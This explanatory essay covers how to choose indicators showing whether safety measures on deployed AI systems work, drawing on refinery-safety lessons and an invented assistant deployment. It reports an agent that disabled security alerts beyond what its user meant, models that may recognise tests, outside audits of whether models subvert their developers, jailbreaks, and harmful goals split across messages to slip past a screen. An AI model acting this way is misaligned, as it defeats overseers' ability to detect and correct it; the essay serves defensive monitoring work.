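# Choosing indicators to show whether deployed AI safety measures are working

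## Why the safety of a deployed AI system has to be inferred

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real conversations or work. Most such systems today run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some only answer questions, while others, called agents, also run code, send messages and change files, often with little supervision. Both kinds can do damage, for example if a chat assistant helps someone make a weapon or an agent deletes a company's records.

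Developers therefore surround their systems with safety measures. A safety measure is anything put in place to prevent or limit harm from a deployed AI system, and four kinds are common:

- Filters scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.
- Monitors follow what an agent does, step by step, and raise an alarm or stop it when an action looks wrong.
- Access limits restrict who may use a system and what the system itself can reach.
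- Human review gives a person the job of judging suspicious cases, or of approving an action before it happens.

It is hard to tell whether the safety measures on a deployed AI system work. Safety depends on what the system would do for anyone who might use it, whatever they might ask, but the operator sees only what it did for the people who have used it. The operator has to infer the rest from indicators, which are observable quantities collected repeatedly to judge whether a safety measure is working.

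Much of the vocabulary for indicators comes from engineers in the chemical industry, who have argued about them for decades. A leading indicator checks whether a safety measure is operating as intended, before harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts failures to achieve the outcome the measure was meant to secure, including near misses, where something went wrong but nobody got hurt. Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008) make roughly this distinction in *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*. For a smoke alarm, pressing the test button every month gives a leading indicator, and counting the fires that broke out while the alarm stayed silent gives a lagging one. That count includes near misses, such as a pan fire that somebody smelled in time.

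An indicator's usefulness depends on its validity, which is how closely it tracks the safety it is meant to measure. If an industrial plant becomes more dangerous but the indicator stays flat, the indicator has low validity, however carefully the data were collected.

### Four reasons why nobody can read safety off directly

Serious harms are rare. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) gives the example of deaths at work. A regulator can calculate a meaningful death rate for a whole industry, and perhaps for a very large company. But a single site may go many years without a death, so its managers have no rate to follow, and one death does not show that safety has got worse. AI developers have the same problem. In a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare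 to show up in routine traffic. The company therefore gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. This search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to real users.

Periods without severe failures also change how people behave. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that each satisfactory use of an AI system raises people's reliance on it, while severe failures are too rare to bring that reliance back down. The paper is a perspective piece and offers no new data for this claim, but people who study industrial accidents make much the same observation.

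Some failures are hidden. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications as well, and disabled security alerts. Anyone relying on those alerts would have had trouble telling whether they had been disabled or there was nothing to report. OpenAI found this case but concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, so the count of failures they caught is a lower limit, and nobody knows how far it is from the true number.

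Human review can also fail without visible signs. Kasneci and Kasneci point to organisations that keep a human reviewer but give that reviewer too little time, evidence or authority to overrule the AI. The approvals continue, so the records don't show that anything has changed.

Operators can't directly observe the harm that a safety measure prevents. Suppose a filter blocks a question about growing a dangerous pathogen. The person asking may have been a student, a novelist, someone who would soon have lost interest, or someone who meant to use the answer. The operator has a record of the block but can't tell whether it prevented an attack, so the number of blocks doesn't show how much harm the filter prevented. OpenAI notes that when safeguards block an agent's action, they also limit what the company can learn about how the model would have behaved without them. An operator could test a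 safeguard by switching it off for a while and comparing the results, but no responsible operator would do this where the worst harms are possible.

Finally, conditions change faster than evidence accumulates. OpenAI gives the example of its test environments, the artificial tasks it uses to check a model before and after release. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as a test. In that case, a good score from last year is evidence only about last year's model. Users, tasks and settings also change, which complicates comparisons between models.

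Rare harms are much harder to detect when the system keeps changing. Watching one system for long enough would eventually reveal even uncommon failures, but an operator who watches for three years will have watched several different systems, and the early observations may have little to do with the one now running.

### Texas City, and a good number about the wrong thing

Operators therefore rely on whatever they can count, and they risk counting something that has little to do with the harm they fear. The best-documented case comes from an oil refinery.

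On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. The tower overflowed, liquid burst from a vent stack, and the vapour cloud it formed exploded. The blast and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

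The refinery's managers were proud of its safety record. They watched the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. Hopkins, citing the CSB's findings, reports that this rate was a third of the industry average before the explosion. In July 2004 the site presented a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader sent supervisors a summary that described the year's safety performance so far in almost the same words.

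By contrast, the yearly count of "loss of containment" incidents, meaning leaks and spills from equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP collected that figure but, in the CSB's judgement, did not base its management decisions on it. The injury rate was a poor guide even to deaths. BP's version counted a death the same as an injury, and in 2004, when three people died at the site, the rate still improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus.

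BP also commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". They added that other companies also relied on injury rates in this way. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* confirms that this was typical of refining and chemical companies at the time. An industry standard for better indicators followed in 2010.

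The injury rate was a bad guide because most injuries come from everyday hazards, so the rate mostly reflects how well a company handles those. Hopkins, a sociologist who has studied several industrial disasters, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns everyday hazards such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns the escape of toxic or flammable material, which can kill many people at once. He remarks that no one in the airline business would use the staff injury rate to judge whether planes are safe to fly in.

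The injury rate may well have been a fair measure of personal safety, for which Baker and colleagues thought BP ran a relatively effective programme. BP's managers drew the wrong inference from the rate, and better data collection would not have prevented that mistake.

The refinery also had the opposite problem, an instrument that measured the right quantity but gave the wrong reading. At 1:04 that afternoon, sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet. The CSB found that the display showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and that the backup high-level alarm never went off. An operator therefore has to check both that an indicator measures the right thing and that it still works.

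### Hopkins's doubts about leading and lagging

Baker and colleagues also blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators instead of leading ones. Hopkins argues convincingly that this diagnosis is confused. The most important new indicator the panel recommended was a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are all lagging indicators. The injury rate misled BP because it measured personal safety, and a leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of ladder inspections, would have misled BP just as badly.

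Hopkins also doubts that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is worth much. A chemical plant could record the share of alarm tests that staff carried out on schedule, the share of alarms that failed when staff tested them, or the number that failed in actual use. Most people would call the first measure leading and the last lagging. Failures during testing are harder to classify, and Hopkins shows that the guide published by the UK Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats them sometimes as leading and sometimes as lagging. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), a guide from an industry-funded body, likewise acknowledges that some "leading" metrics are really lagging indicators of a single failed barrier. The National Academies' *Glossary* uses "lagging" more narrowly, only for incidents above a set severity, which would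 leave out many near misses.

Under the definitions given earlier, a failed test is a leading indicator because it shows, before any harm occurs, that the measure isn't working as intended. The label matters little, and Travers and colleagues, who worked for the regulator that published the guide, tell companies not to worry too much about it as long as the data give early warning that a control is deteriorating. The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is still a useful reminder to collect both kinds of evidence.

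Hopkins would count the failures themselves if they happen often enough to calculate a meaningful rate. Otherwise, he would move back along the chain of causes, from explosions to leaks and from leaks to failed tests, and stop at the first thing frequent enough to count, because every step away from the harm adds an assumption. His example is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure was killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the deaths continued at the same rate, he says, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

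He is especially wary of counting activities such as inspections, because a plant can carry out every inspection on time and find that much of its equipment fails, or fall behind on inspections while all of its equipment works.

The advice to count failures applies only in part to AI. A leak at a refinery usually leaves a puddle, a smell or a gas reading. When a harmful answer gets past a filter, it does so because the operator's software can't distinguish that conversation from any other. The failures in use that Hopkins would rank first are therefore the ones an AI operator is worst placed to count, and the operator may have to use indicators further removed from the harm than it would if rarity were the only problem.

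### An invented deployment

A hypothetical company runs an AI assistant that has 10 million conversations a month. The company has three safety measures against requests for help with severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. An automatic screen reads each conversation and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers read the flagged conversations and decide whether the request was truly dangerous. If it was, the company bans the account.

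The easiest measure for this invented operator to check each month is the number of conversations that the screen flags. A rise could mean that more people are asking for dangerous help, that an update has made the screen more sensitive, or that a university course on epidemics has just begun. A fall is just as hard to interpret, because a screen that has stopped working also produces fewer flags.

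The company could also track how quickly the reviewers clear the queue, how often they agree with the screen, and how often two of them reach the same verdict on the same conversation. Speed measures activity and has the weakness that Hopkins describes, because reviewers can clear a queue on time by reading carelessly. Agreement between reviewers is a closer measure of the quality of their work, though two tired reviewers can agree on the wrong answer.

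Account bans are easy to count and look impressive in a board report. They are also the figure most likely to repeat the mistake made at BP's Texas City refinery, where managers treated a low rate of personal injuries as evidence that the plant was safe before the 2005 explosion. A rise in bans might reflect stricter reviewers, or one person who opens a new account after each ban, and neither has much to do with how many dangerous requests got through.

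To learn about harmful conversations that the screen missed, the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the screen having noticed something. Reviewers could read a random sample of the conversations it passed, but these harms are so rare that nearly everything in the sample will be innocent. The operator could also send harmless imitations of dangerous requests through the live system to see whether the screen catches them, but the results apply to real requests only if the imitations resemble them. It could also wait for reports from the police, journalists or outside researchers. These are about as close to the actual harm as evidence gets, but they may arrive long after the harm or never.

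The operator could collect all of these and still not know which to trust, because nobody at this invented company has yet written down what the screen, the reviewers and the bans are each supposed to achieve.

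## Stating what each safety measure must achieve and how it could fail

An operator that chooses indicators from the data it already has will measure only what its software happens to log. At the invented company, that means flags, bans and the length of the review queue. Suppose the company adds a voice version of its assistant and an engineer forgets to connect it to the screen. Voice conversations then produce no flags, review cases or bans, so all three figures look much as they did before. Staff would be far more likely to check for this gap if they had written down that the screen must read every conversation and then asked how that could fail.

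A statement of this kind is a safety claim, which describes what a safety measure achieves and is specific enough to be false. "Our filters are robust" doesn't qualify, because it's unclear what observation would contradict it. A failure mode is a particular way a safety measure can stop working, such as the missing connection. For twenty years, the chemical industry has had a written procedure for deriving indicators from claims and failure modes.

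### From a scenario to an indicator

The procedure comes from *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guide whose treatment of failed tests Hopkins criticised. Of its six steps, the first covers staffing, steps 2 to 4 cover choosing the indicators, and the last two cover collecting data and reviewing the results.

In Step 2, managers decide whether they want indicators for a whole company, a site or a single plant, and then describe the accidents that could happen there. For each accident, they look for the immediate cause, such as corrosion or overfilling. HSE advises them to consult the workforce and to look especially closely at places where near misses or audits have exposed a weakness.

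In step 3, the managers list the controls that prevent each accident or limit the damage, and describe what success looks like for each. HSE calls this the "desired safety outcome" and warns that without it nobody can identify an indicator that shows success. Describing the outcome can be surprisingly hard for a control that has existed for years, so the guide suggests asking why the control is there, what it does for safety, and what would happen without it. The managers then choose one lagging indicator that shows directly whether the control is achieving its outcome.

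In step 4, managers identify each control's critical elements, the parts that have to work for the control to deliver its outcome. Good candidates are tasks that staff must get right every time, tasks they do most often, and anything that tends to deteriorate. Each critical element gets a leading indicator with a tolerance, which is the point at which a deviation is reported to senior management. A tolerance of zero for overdue maintenance means that every job must be finished on schedule, but a company may accept some delay. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, not the person who runs the activity. That seems wise, since the person who runs it has a reason to prefer a generous one.

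The guide works through the example of a site that stores liquid chemicals for other companies. It has 160 large tanks, a jetty where ships unload and gantries where road tankers fill up. The tanks hold chemicals including petrol, methanol and concentrated sulphuric acid. Overfilling a tank while the instruments give no warning could cause a disaster, much as happened with the tower at Texas City. One of the controls against this is "instrumentation and alarms".

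The desired outcome for that control is that instruments and alarms correctly show when conditions go beyond safe limits. HSE considers four lagging indicators:

- the number of times a tank or road tanker overflows because a level gauge or alarm failed
- the number of times one ends up at the wrong pressure for the same reason
- the number of transfers at the wrong flow rate or pressure because a meter or alarm failed
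- the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, either in use or during testing

It keeps only the last because that one includes the other three. This indicator also detects a failed alarm on days when there is no overfilling.

The critical elements are that instruments read correctly, alarms go off at the right point, staff test and calibrate the equipment, and staff repair faults in time. Each suggests a leading indicator. HSE keeps two, the share of tests and the share of repairs that staff complete on schedule. It drops the share of alarms that go off at the right point, reasoning that the testing and maintenance system already covers this.

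Hopkins's warning about counting activities would apply if the share of completed tests were the only indicator, but here the lagging indicator counts the alarms found not to work. Tracking completed tests also helps prevent misreading the failure count. If staff stop testing, they find fewer faults and the number of failures falls, which could be mistaken for an improvement unless somebody notices that the number of completed tests has fallen too. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

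The guide isn't consistent about this, though. For inspection and maintenance, another control at the same site, HSE rejects progress against the inspection schedule as an indicator. It prefers the share of equipment that performs to specification when staff inspect it, because that figure is much closer to the desired outcome. By the same reasoning, HSE would have chosen the share of alarms that go off at the right point.

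Most of this applies easily to AI, but the lagging indicator in step 3 is difficult. When choosing between candidates, HSE suggests asking of a bad outcome, "would you know when this had happened?" The operator of a filter often wouldn't know, whereas staff at a storage site usually would. An AI operator can partly solve this by running tests whose correct answer it already knows, because the storage site's indicator counts failures during testing as well as in use.

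### Tying each number to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, treats an indicator's link to a claim as part of the indicator. The standard relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a tree. The top claim is that the whole product is safe. Narrower claims below it together support that claim, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom.

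The standard's safety performance indicator consists of a metric, a threshold, and the claim in the safety case to which they belong. Suppose a car maker claims that its driving software seldom gets into situations it can't handle. The metric might be the number of times per thousand kilometres that the car unexpectedly falls back on its emergency systems, with a threshold of one. If the cars on the road exceed that threshold, the maker has evidence against the claim and can see which larger claims depended on it. Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to look for the root cause of each breach, and they list responses that range from driving more slowly to taking the fleet off the road.

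Breaches of the narrower claims happen more often and usually do less damage, because other safeguards can still prevent an accident when one part is faulty. These breaches are therefore useful as early warnings. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

A safety performance indicator can count against a claim far more easily than it can support one. Ratiu and colleagues explain that a breach of the threshold means the claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach. If the car in the example regularly misjudged situations without noticing, it would never fall back on its emergency systems, and the metric would stay at zero. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can monitor, so some have no indicator.

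A breach counts against the claim, and somebody has to explain it. Calling the claim false after every breach would be a bit strong, because a sensor may be faulty or a small sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

A period without a breach is worth something too, but how much depends on how likely a breach would have been if the claim were false. Take some invented figures. An operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a claim is false, and its indicator never breaches the threshold while the claim is true. If the indicator would expose a false claim nine times out of ten in any given month, then a month without a breach brings the operator's 20 percent down to about 2 percent:

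(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

If the indicator would expose a false claim only one time in ten, the same uneventful month brings it down to about 18 percent:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.184

Two indicators can both show green on a dashboard even though only one would change if the safety measure failed. To tell them apart, the operator needs some idea of what each would show in that case.

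One objection that Ratiu and colleagues raise against their own argument is that there may be no set of indicators good enough for a complex system in a changing environment. They respond by adding indicators that monitor the other indicators, which a later section discusses.

### Control targets for frontier AI

A standard for self-driving cars requires thresholds. The closest equivalent for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI developers manage risk. The framework borrows heavily from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

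Campos and colleagues divide indicators into two groups. Key risk indicators are proxies for the size of the danger. The most important ones measure what a model can do, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, but others can track the outside world, such as how often criminals use language models. Key control indicators are proxies for how well the safety measures work. For a deployed model, Campos and colleagues suggest its score on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, or the number of jailbroken interactions per month. Like any count of caught failures, the monthly number is only a lower limit on how many occurred.

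Risk indicators and control indicators work in pairs. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach its own, and if the developer can't achieve that, it has to put development on hold. Both thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits to staying below. Campos and colleagues point out that fixing any two of these three values, the risk tolerance and the two thresholds, determines the third.

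In a simplified example with invented figures, experts put the yearly chance of a particular catastrophe at 5 percent for a model without safeguards, and the highest tolerable chance is 0.5 percent. The safeguards must then remove at least 90 percent of the risk. If the next model would raise the risk without safeguards to 10 percent, they must remove at least 95 percent, so a safety measure can become inadequate even if it hasn't changed.

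The 5 percent figure is the least reliable part. Campos and colleagues would get such numbers by breaking each scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate them, preferably from measurements. In their example, which they label as fictional, a model scoring 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, would need a particular level of protection against theft to keep the risk of large economic damage below 1 percent a year. They concede that links like this are hard to establish with current methods. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the calculated risk remaining after safeguards will be off by the same factor.

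Even without trustworthy estimates of risk, developers could state how well their safeguards must perform, but hardly any have. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies, the public documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent if it didn't mention the matter to 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

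In the 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best provisions from the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 percent.

No company scored above 10 percent, the mark for barely acknowledging a subject, on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues looked for thresholds such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent and found none in any of the frameworks. Targets stated in words were more common. OpenAI scored 75 percent for these because it separates three requirements for its safeguards: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and reserving some access for trusted users. Meta, which promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, scored 10 percent.

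There are reasons to be careful with the overall scores. The benchmark is the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also helped write the assessment, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own ideal. The assessment discloses that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent. The frameworks have also changed since the assessment, and Anthropic replaced the version assessed in February 2026. The finding about measurable targets is more reliable because anyone can check a framework for a number. But it covers only what companies commit to in these documents, so a company could track its jailbreak rate every day and publish it elsewhere without changing its score.

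A numerical target also has to specify who is attacking the system, with what, for how long and on which version, or it will be too vague to be false. For example, a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent could mean that fewer than one in a hundred prompts from an old public list gets through, or that fewer than one in a hundred experts succeeds after a week of trying. The second would be a far stronger claim.

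### Claims that an outsider could test

Some developers have begun to let outsiders check claims about models at work inside the company. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who develop them. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about what the company calls subversion:

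- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim shows the asymmetry from UL 4600 most clearly. A single confirmed attempt would refute it, but a search that finds none supports it only to the extent that the search would have detected an attempt. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If Apollo concluded that OpenAI couldn't reliably detect such reasoning, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence.

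Outside assessors can also test only what they have access to. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo includes. Readers of the eventual reports will need to check which models and dates each conclusion covers before applying it to other models or periods.

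"Would be detectable" is also still some way from a measurable claim, because it leaves out how often, by whom and how soon. The recommendations in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* come closer. GovAI is a research organisation that works on AI governance, and offline monitoring means examining the records of what an agent did after it has done it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about theirs, as far as GovAI knows. It asks companies to report four figures:

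- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks (invented records of an agent misbehaving) that the monitoring system passes to human reviewers
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Each figure gives a company something definite to claim, and an outsider with enough access could check it. The first three also combine. Suppose a company monitors 80 percent of its agents' output, its system passes 70 percent of synthetic attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90 percent of what they receive. If real attacks are as likely in monitored output as elsewhere, and no easier or harder to spot than the synthetic ones, the company would catch about half of them:

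0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

None of the three figures looks alarming, and a company that published only the last could seem to catch nine attacks in ten. GovAI adds a fifth recommendation, that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, because otherwise the shares passed on and escalated are weak evidence about real attacks.

### Seven candidates for the invented deployment

The invented company can now do what nobody there had done before. Its scenario is that someone uses the assistant to get real help with a weapon capable of mass harm. Its controls are the screen, the reviewers and the bans. For each of them the managers write down claims, with numbers that are as invented as the company:

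- On every product route, the screen flags at least 90 percent of dangerous requests of the kinds the company already knows.
- A skilled outsider who looks for new kinds of dangerous request needs at least 20 hours to get a first one past the screen.
- Reviewers act on every flagged case within 24 hours.
- No more than 5 percent of banned users are back within 30 days.

Then they list five ways the claims could become false. The first claim fails if an update makes the screen miss request types it used to catch, or if a product route bypasses the screen, as the voice version did. The second fails if the screen misses new kinds of request, the third if flagged cases wait too long, and the fourth if banned users return.

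The discussion produces seven candidate indicators. Five are based on failure modes. Colleagues propose the other two, the number of flags and the share of staff trained, because the company already has the figures.

| Candidate indicator | What the company would record | Failure mode it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate on planted tests | Share of planted tests, sent through every route, that the screen flags | Screen misses known request types after an update; a route bypasses the screen |
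| Score on a fixed benchmark | Share of a stored list of dangerous requests that the screen flags when engineers run it on the list | Screen misses known request types after an update |
| Outside testers' time to first success | Hours that hired experts need to get a first dangerous request past the screen | Screen misses new kinds of request |
| Time from flag to action | Hours between a flag and the reviewers' decision | Flagged cases wait too long |
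| Rate of return after bans | Share of banned users whom the company finds using the assistant again | Banned users return |
| Number of flags | Conversations that the screen flags each month | None in particular |
| Share of staff trained | Share of reviewers who have completed their training | None directly |

A planted test is one of the harmless imitations described earlier, sent through the live system. The benchmark may contain very similar requests, but engineers feed those straight to the screen. The screen can therefore get a perfect benchmark score even if the voice assistant doesn't use it. A planted test spoken to the voice assistant would expose this gap because it would go unflagged.

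Even then, the company has to keep the words "on every product route" in its claim. Suppose it has ten routes and sends the same number of tests through each. If the screen blocks every test on nine routes and none on the tenth, the overall block rate is 90 percent. A company looking only at that average would conclude that it had met its target, even though one route was unprotected. In the terms of UL 4600, the metric has to be the block rate on each route, with the threshold applied to each one separately.

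The rate of return includes only the returning users whom the company recognises. A rise above 5 percent is therefore evidence against the claim, but a low rate may just mean that returning users have become harder to recognise.

The number of flags depends on both the demand for dangerous help and the screen's sensitivity. Campos and colleagues would separate these, treating the first as risk and the second as control. Nobody could set a sensible tolerance for the number of flags without knowing which of the two had changed. Training is less closely connected to the claims. Untrained reviewers might work more slowly or make worse decisions, but the company would see slow work sooner in the time from flag to action, and none of its four claims covers whether the decisions are right. If the managers care about that, and they probably should, they need a fifth claim.

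The list also lacks a lagging indicator for the screen, which HSE would ask for. The obvious one is the number of truly dangerous conversations that the screen let through. The company depends on outside reports to learn of these, so it can investigate each one but can't calculate a monthly rate.

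## Narrowing the candidates to a small set

The invented company could track all seven of its candidates, but they cover only one kind of harm. If the managers did the same exercise for fraud, self-harm and leaks of private data, they would soon have dozens of indicators to review.

HSE warns that busy managers lose interest in a long list of indicators, which is one reason to keep the number down. Each indicator also takes staff time to collect and interpret, and longer lists produce more false alarms. If each indicator has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm in a month when nothing is wrong, and these false alarms are independent, a company with three indicators gets at least one false alarm in 14 percent of such months (1 − 0.95³). With twenty indicators, it gets at least one in 64 percent. People who investigate an alarm most months and find nothing will probably take less care over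 the next one.

A short list of indicators misses some problems, especially if the indicators are broad averages. McGlynn (2003) measured how often patients in the United States received the care recommended for them. The rates varied little by type of care, from 52.2 percent for screening to 58.5 percent for follow-up, but widely by condition, from 78.7 percent for cataracts to 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence. A health official who watched only the rates by type of care would not have known how rarely patients with alcohol dependence received the recommended care.

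Other failures never get onto the list. Kasneci and Kasneci describe users who spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages, so that a check of any single message finds nothing wrong. The invented company's screen reads one conversation at a time, so it could miss a request that a patient user spreads over several. Of the seven candidates, only the outside testers would have much chance of discovering this.

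HSE addresses blind spots by arguing that monitoring a few critical controls gives a sufficient overview, provided that trouble in one of them triggers a wider review. It also recommends audits alongside the indicators, because an audit can uncover a weakness that needs its own indicator. Relying on a few controls makes sense where weaknesses have a common cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, because one neglected control then suggests others. It makes less sense for the invented company, where an engineer's failure to connect the voice assistant to the screen has no effect on how quickly reviewers clear their queue. The company's short list therefore needs to cover different failures, and picking the indicators that look best individually may not achieve that.

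### Six tests for screening candidates

The company first removes candidates that would reveal little even with careful data collection. It uses six tests, which a few people can apply on paper before anyone pays for new data: closeness to the claim, unambiguous direction, response to real change, speed, cost and resistance to gaming.

To judge closeness, the managers can list what must be true for a good reading to mean that the claim holds. A high block rate on planted tests supports the company's first claim if the planted requests resemble real ones. The list for the share of staff trained is much longer, because the training must teach the right things, and reviewers must remember them and have time to apply them on a busy day. If a plant's leading indicators look poor while the lagging indicator is fine, HSE suspects that the leading ones are too far from the control that matters. Its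 example is also about training, with a company that counts completed induction courses although safety depends on competence in one particular task.

The company therefore drops the share of staff trained as an indicator. If it later adds a claim about the quality of reviewers' decisions, the share of test cases they judge correctly would be a much closer measure.

An indicator has an unambiguous direction if everyone can agree, before the data arrive, whether a rise is good or bad news. The number of flags fails this test. Suppose that in an ordinary month people make 100 dangerous requests. The screen catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 910 harmless conversations, which makes 1,000 flags. The next month there are 1,090. One possible reason is that dangerous requests have doubled and the screen works as well as before:

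180 + 910 = 1,090

Another is that there are still 100 dangerous requests but an update has made the screen worse, so that it catches only 80 of them and wrongly flags 1,010 harmless conversations:

80 + 1,010 = 1,090

The first calls for investigating the attackers and the second for repairing the screen, but the total is the same in both cases, so the company drops this candidate too. It can keep recording flags to work out how many reviewers it needs, as long as nobody cites the total as evidence that the screen works.

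One way to judge whether an indicator responds to real change is to imagine that the safety measure has stopped working and ask what the indicator would then read. If requests on one route were bypassing the screen, for example, the results of planted tests would change but the benchmark score wouldn't. An indicator that has long been at its maximum is also suspect. If the screen has scored 100 percent on the benchmark for a year, the stored requests may be so easy that a much worse screen would pass them too.

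Speed is the time between a failure and a visible change in the indicator, and what counts as fast enough depends on how quickly harm could follow. Planted tests can run every day, but outside testers may come only a few times a year, so the screen could miss a new kind of request for months before they arrive. The rate of return after bans is also slow, because the company has to wait 30 days to get a complete figure for each group of banned users.

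Cost needs only a rough estimate at this stage. HSE finds that companies usually already collect most of the data they need, for other purposes such as quality control. Having the data is convenient, but it doesn't make a candidate a good indicator. The company listed the two candidates it has just rejected because it already had the figures for them.

The last test is how easily someone could improve the number without improving safety. Reviewers could shorten the time from flag to action by reading carelessly, and engineers could tune the screen until it recognised the requests in the stored benchmark and few others.

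No candidate does well on all six tests, so the company needs a policy on which failures to accept. It has reason enough to drop an indicator that clearly fails on closeness, direction or response, because these determine whether the indicator carries any information about the claim. Being slow, expensive or open to gaming is a matter of degree, and a second indicator can often make up for it. The rate of return after bans is a borderline case because it also depends on how well the company recognises returning users. It stays on the list because the company knows when it has changed its recognition methods, whereas it has no independent count of how many people are seeking dangerous help.

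### Asking a panel of experts

Five candidates remain, and the company has to decide how well each would reveal each failure mode. It has hardly any data on this, so it must rely on judgement, preferably without leaving the decision to the most senior person.

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to operate, because clinical trials seldom cover a patient's exact combination of symptoms, history and test results. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which combines the available evidence with the judgement of a panel. RAND calls it "a leading paradigm for quality assessment in medicine".

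*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains the method. The organisers review the scientific literature and write a list of detailed clinical scenarios. They send both to a panel, often of nine experts, who rate each scenario from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms of the operation greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 means that the two are about equal or that the panellist can't judge. Panellists must ignore the cost of the operation.

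The panelists rate everything twice. In the first round they work at home without consulting each other. They then meet for a day or two under a trained moderator, and each receives a sheet with their own ratings and the distribution of everyone's. They discuss the scenarios on which they differ most, and then each rates every scenario again individually.

Fitch and colleagues want the discussion to separate real differences of opinion from those caused by tiredness or misunderstanding. Panellists sometimes discover that they were imagining different patients, in which case they can split the scenario in two. The moderator doesn't try to produce a consensus. This is a change from the Delphi method of the 1950s, from which the method developed, in which experts answered anonymous questionnaires repeatedly until their opinions converged or stopped changing.

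The operation is appropriate for a scenario if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. The operation is also uncertain if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. For a panel of nine, disagreement means at least three members gave a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three gave one from 7 to 9.

Researchers first used these ratings to judge the quality of care patients had received. They compared the ratings with medical records to find the share of operations that surgeons had performed for inappropriate reasons, which is itself a quality indicator. Health researchers also use such panels to choose indicators, by having members rate how well each proposed indicator would measure the quality of care.

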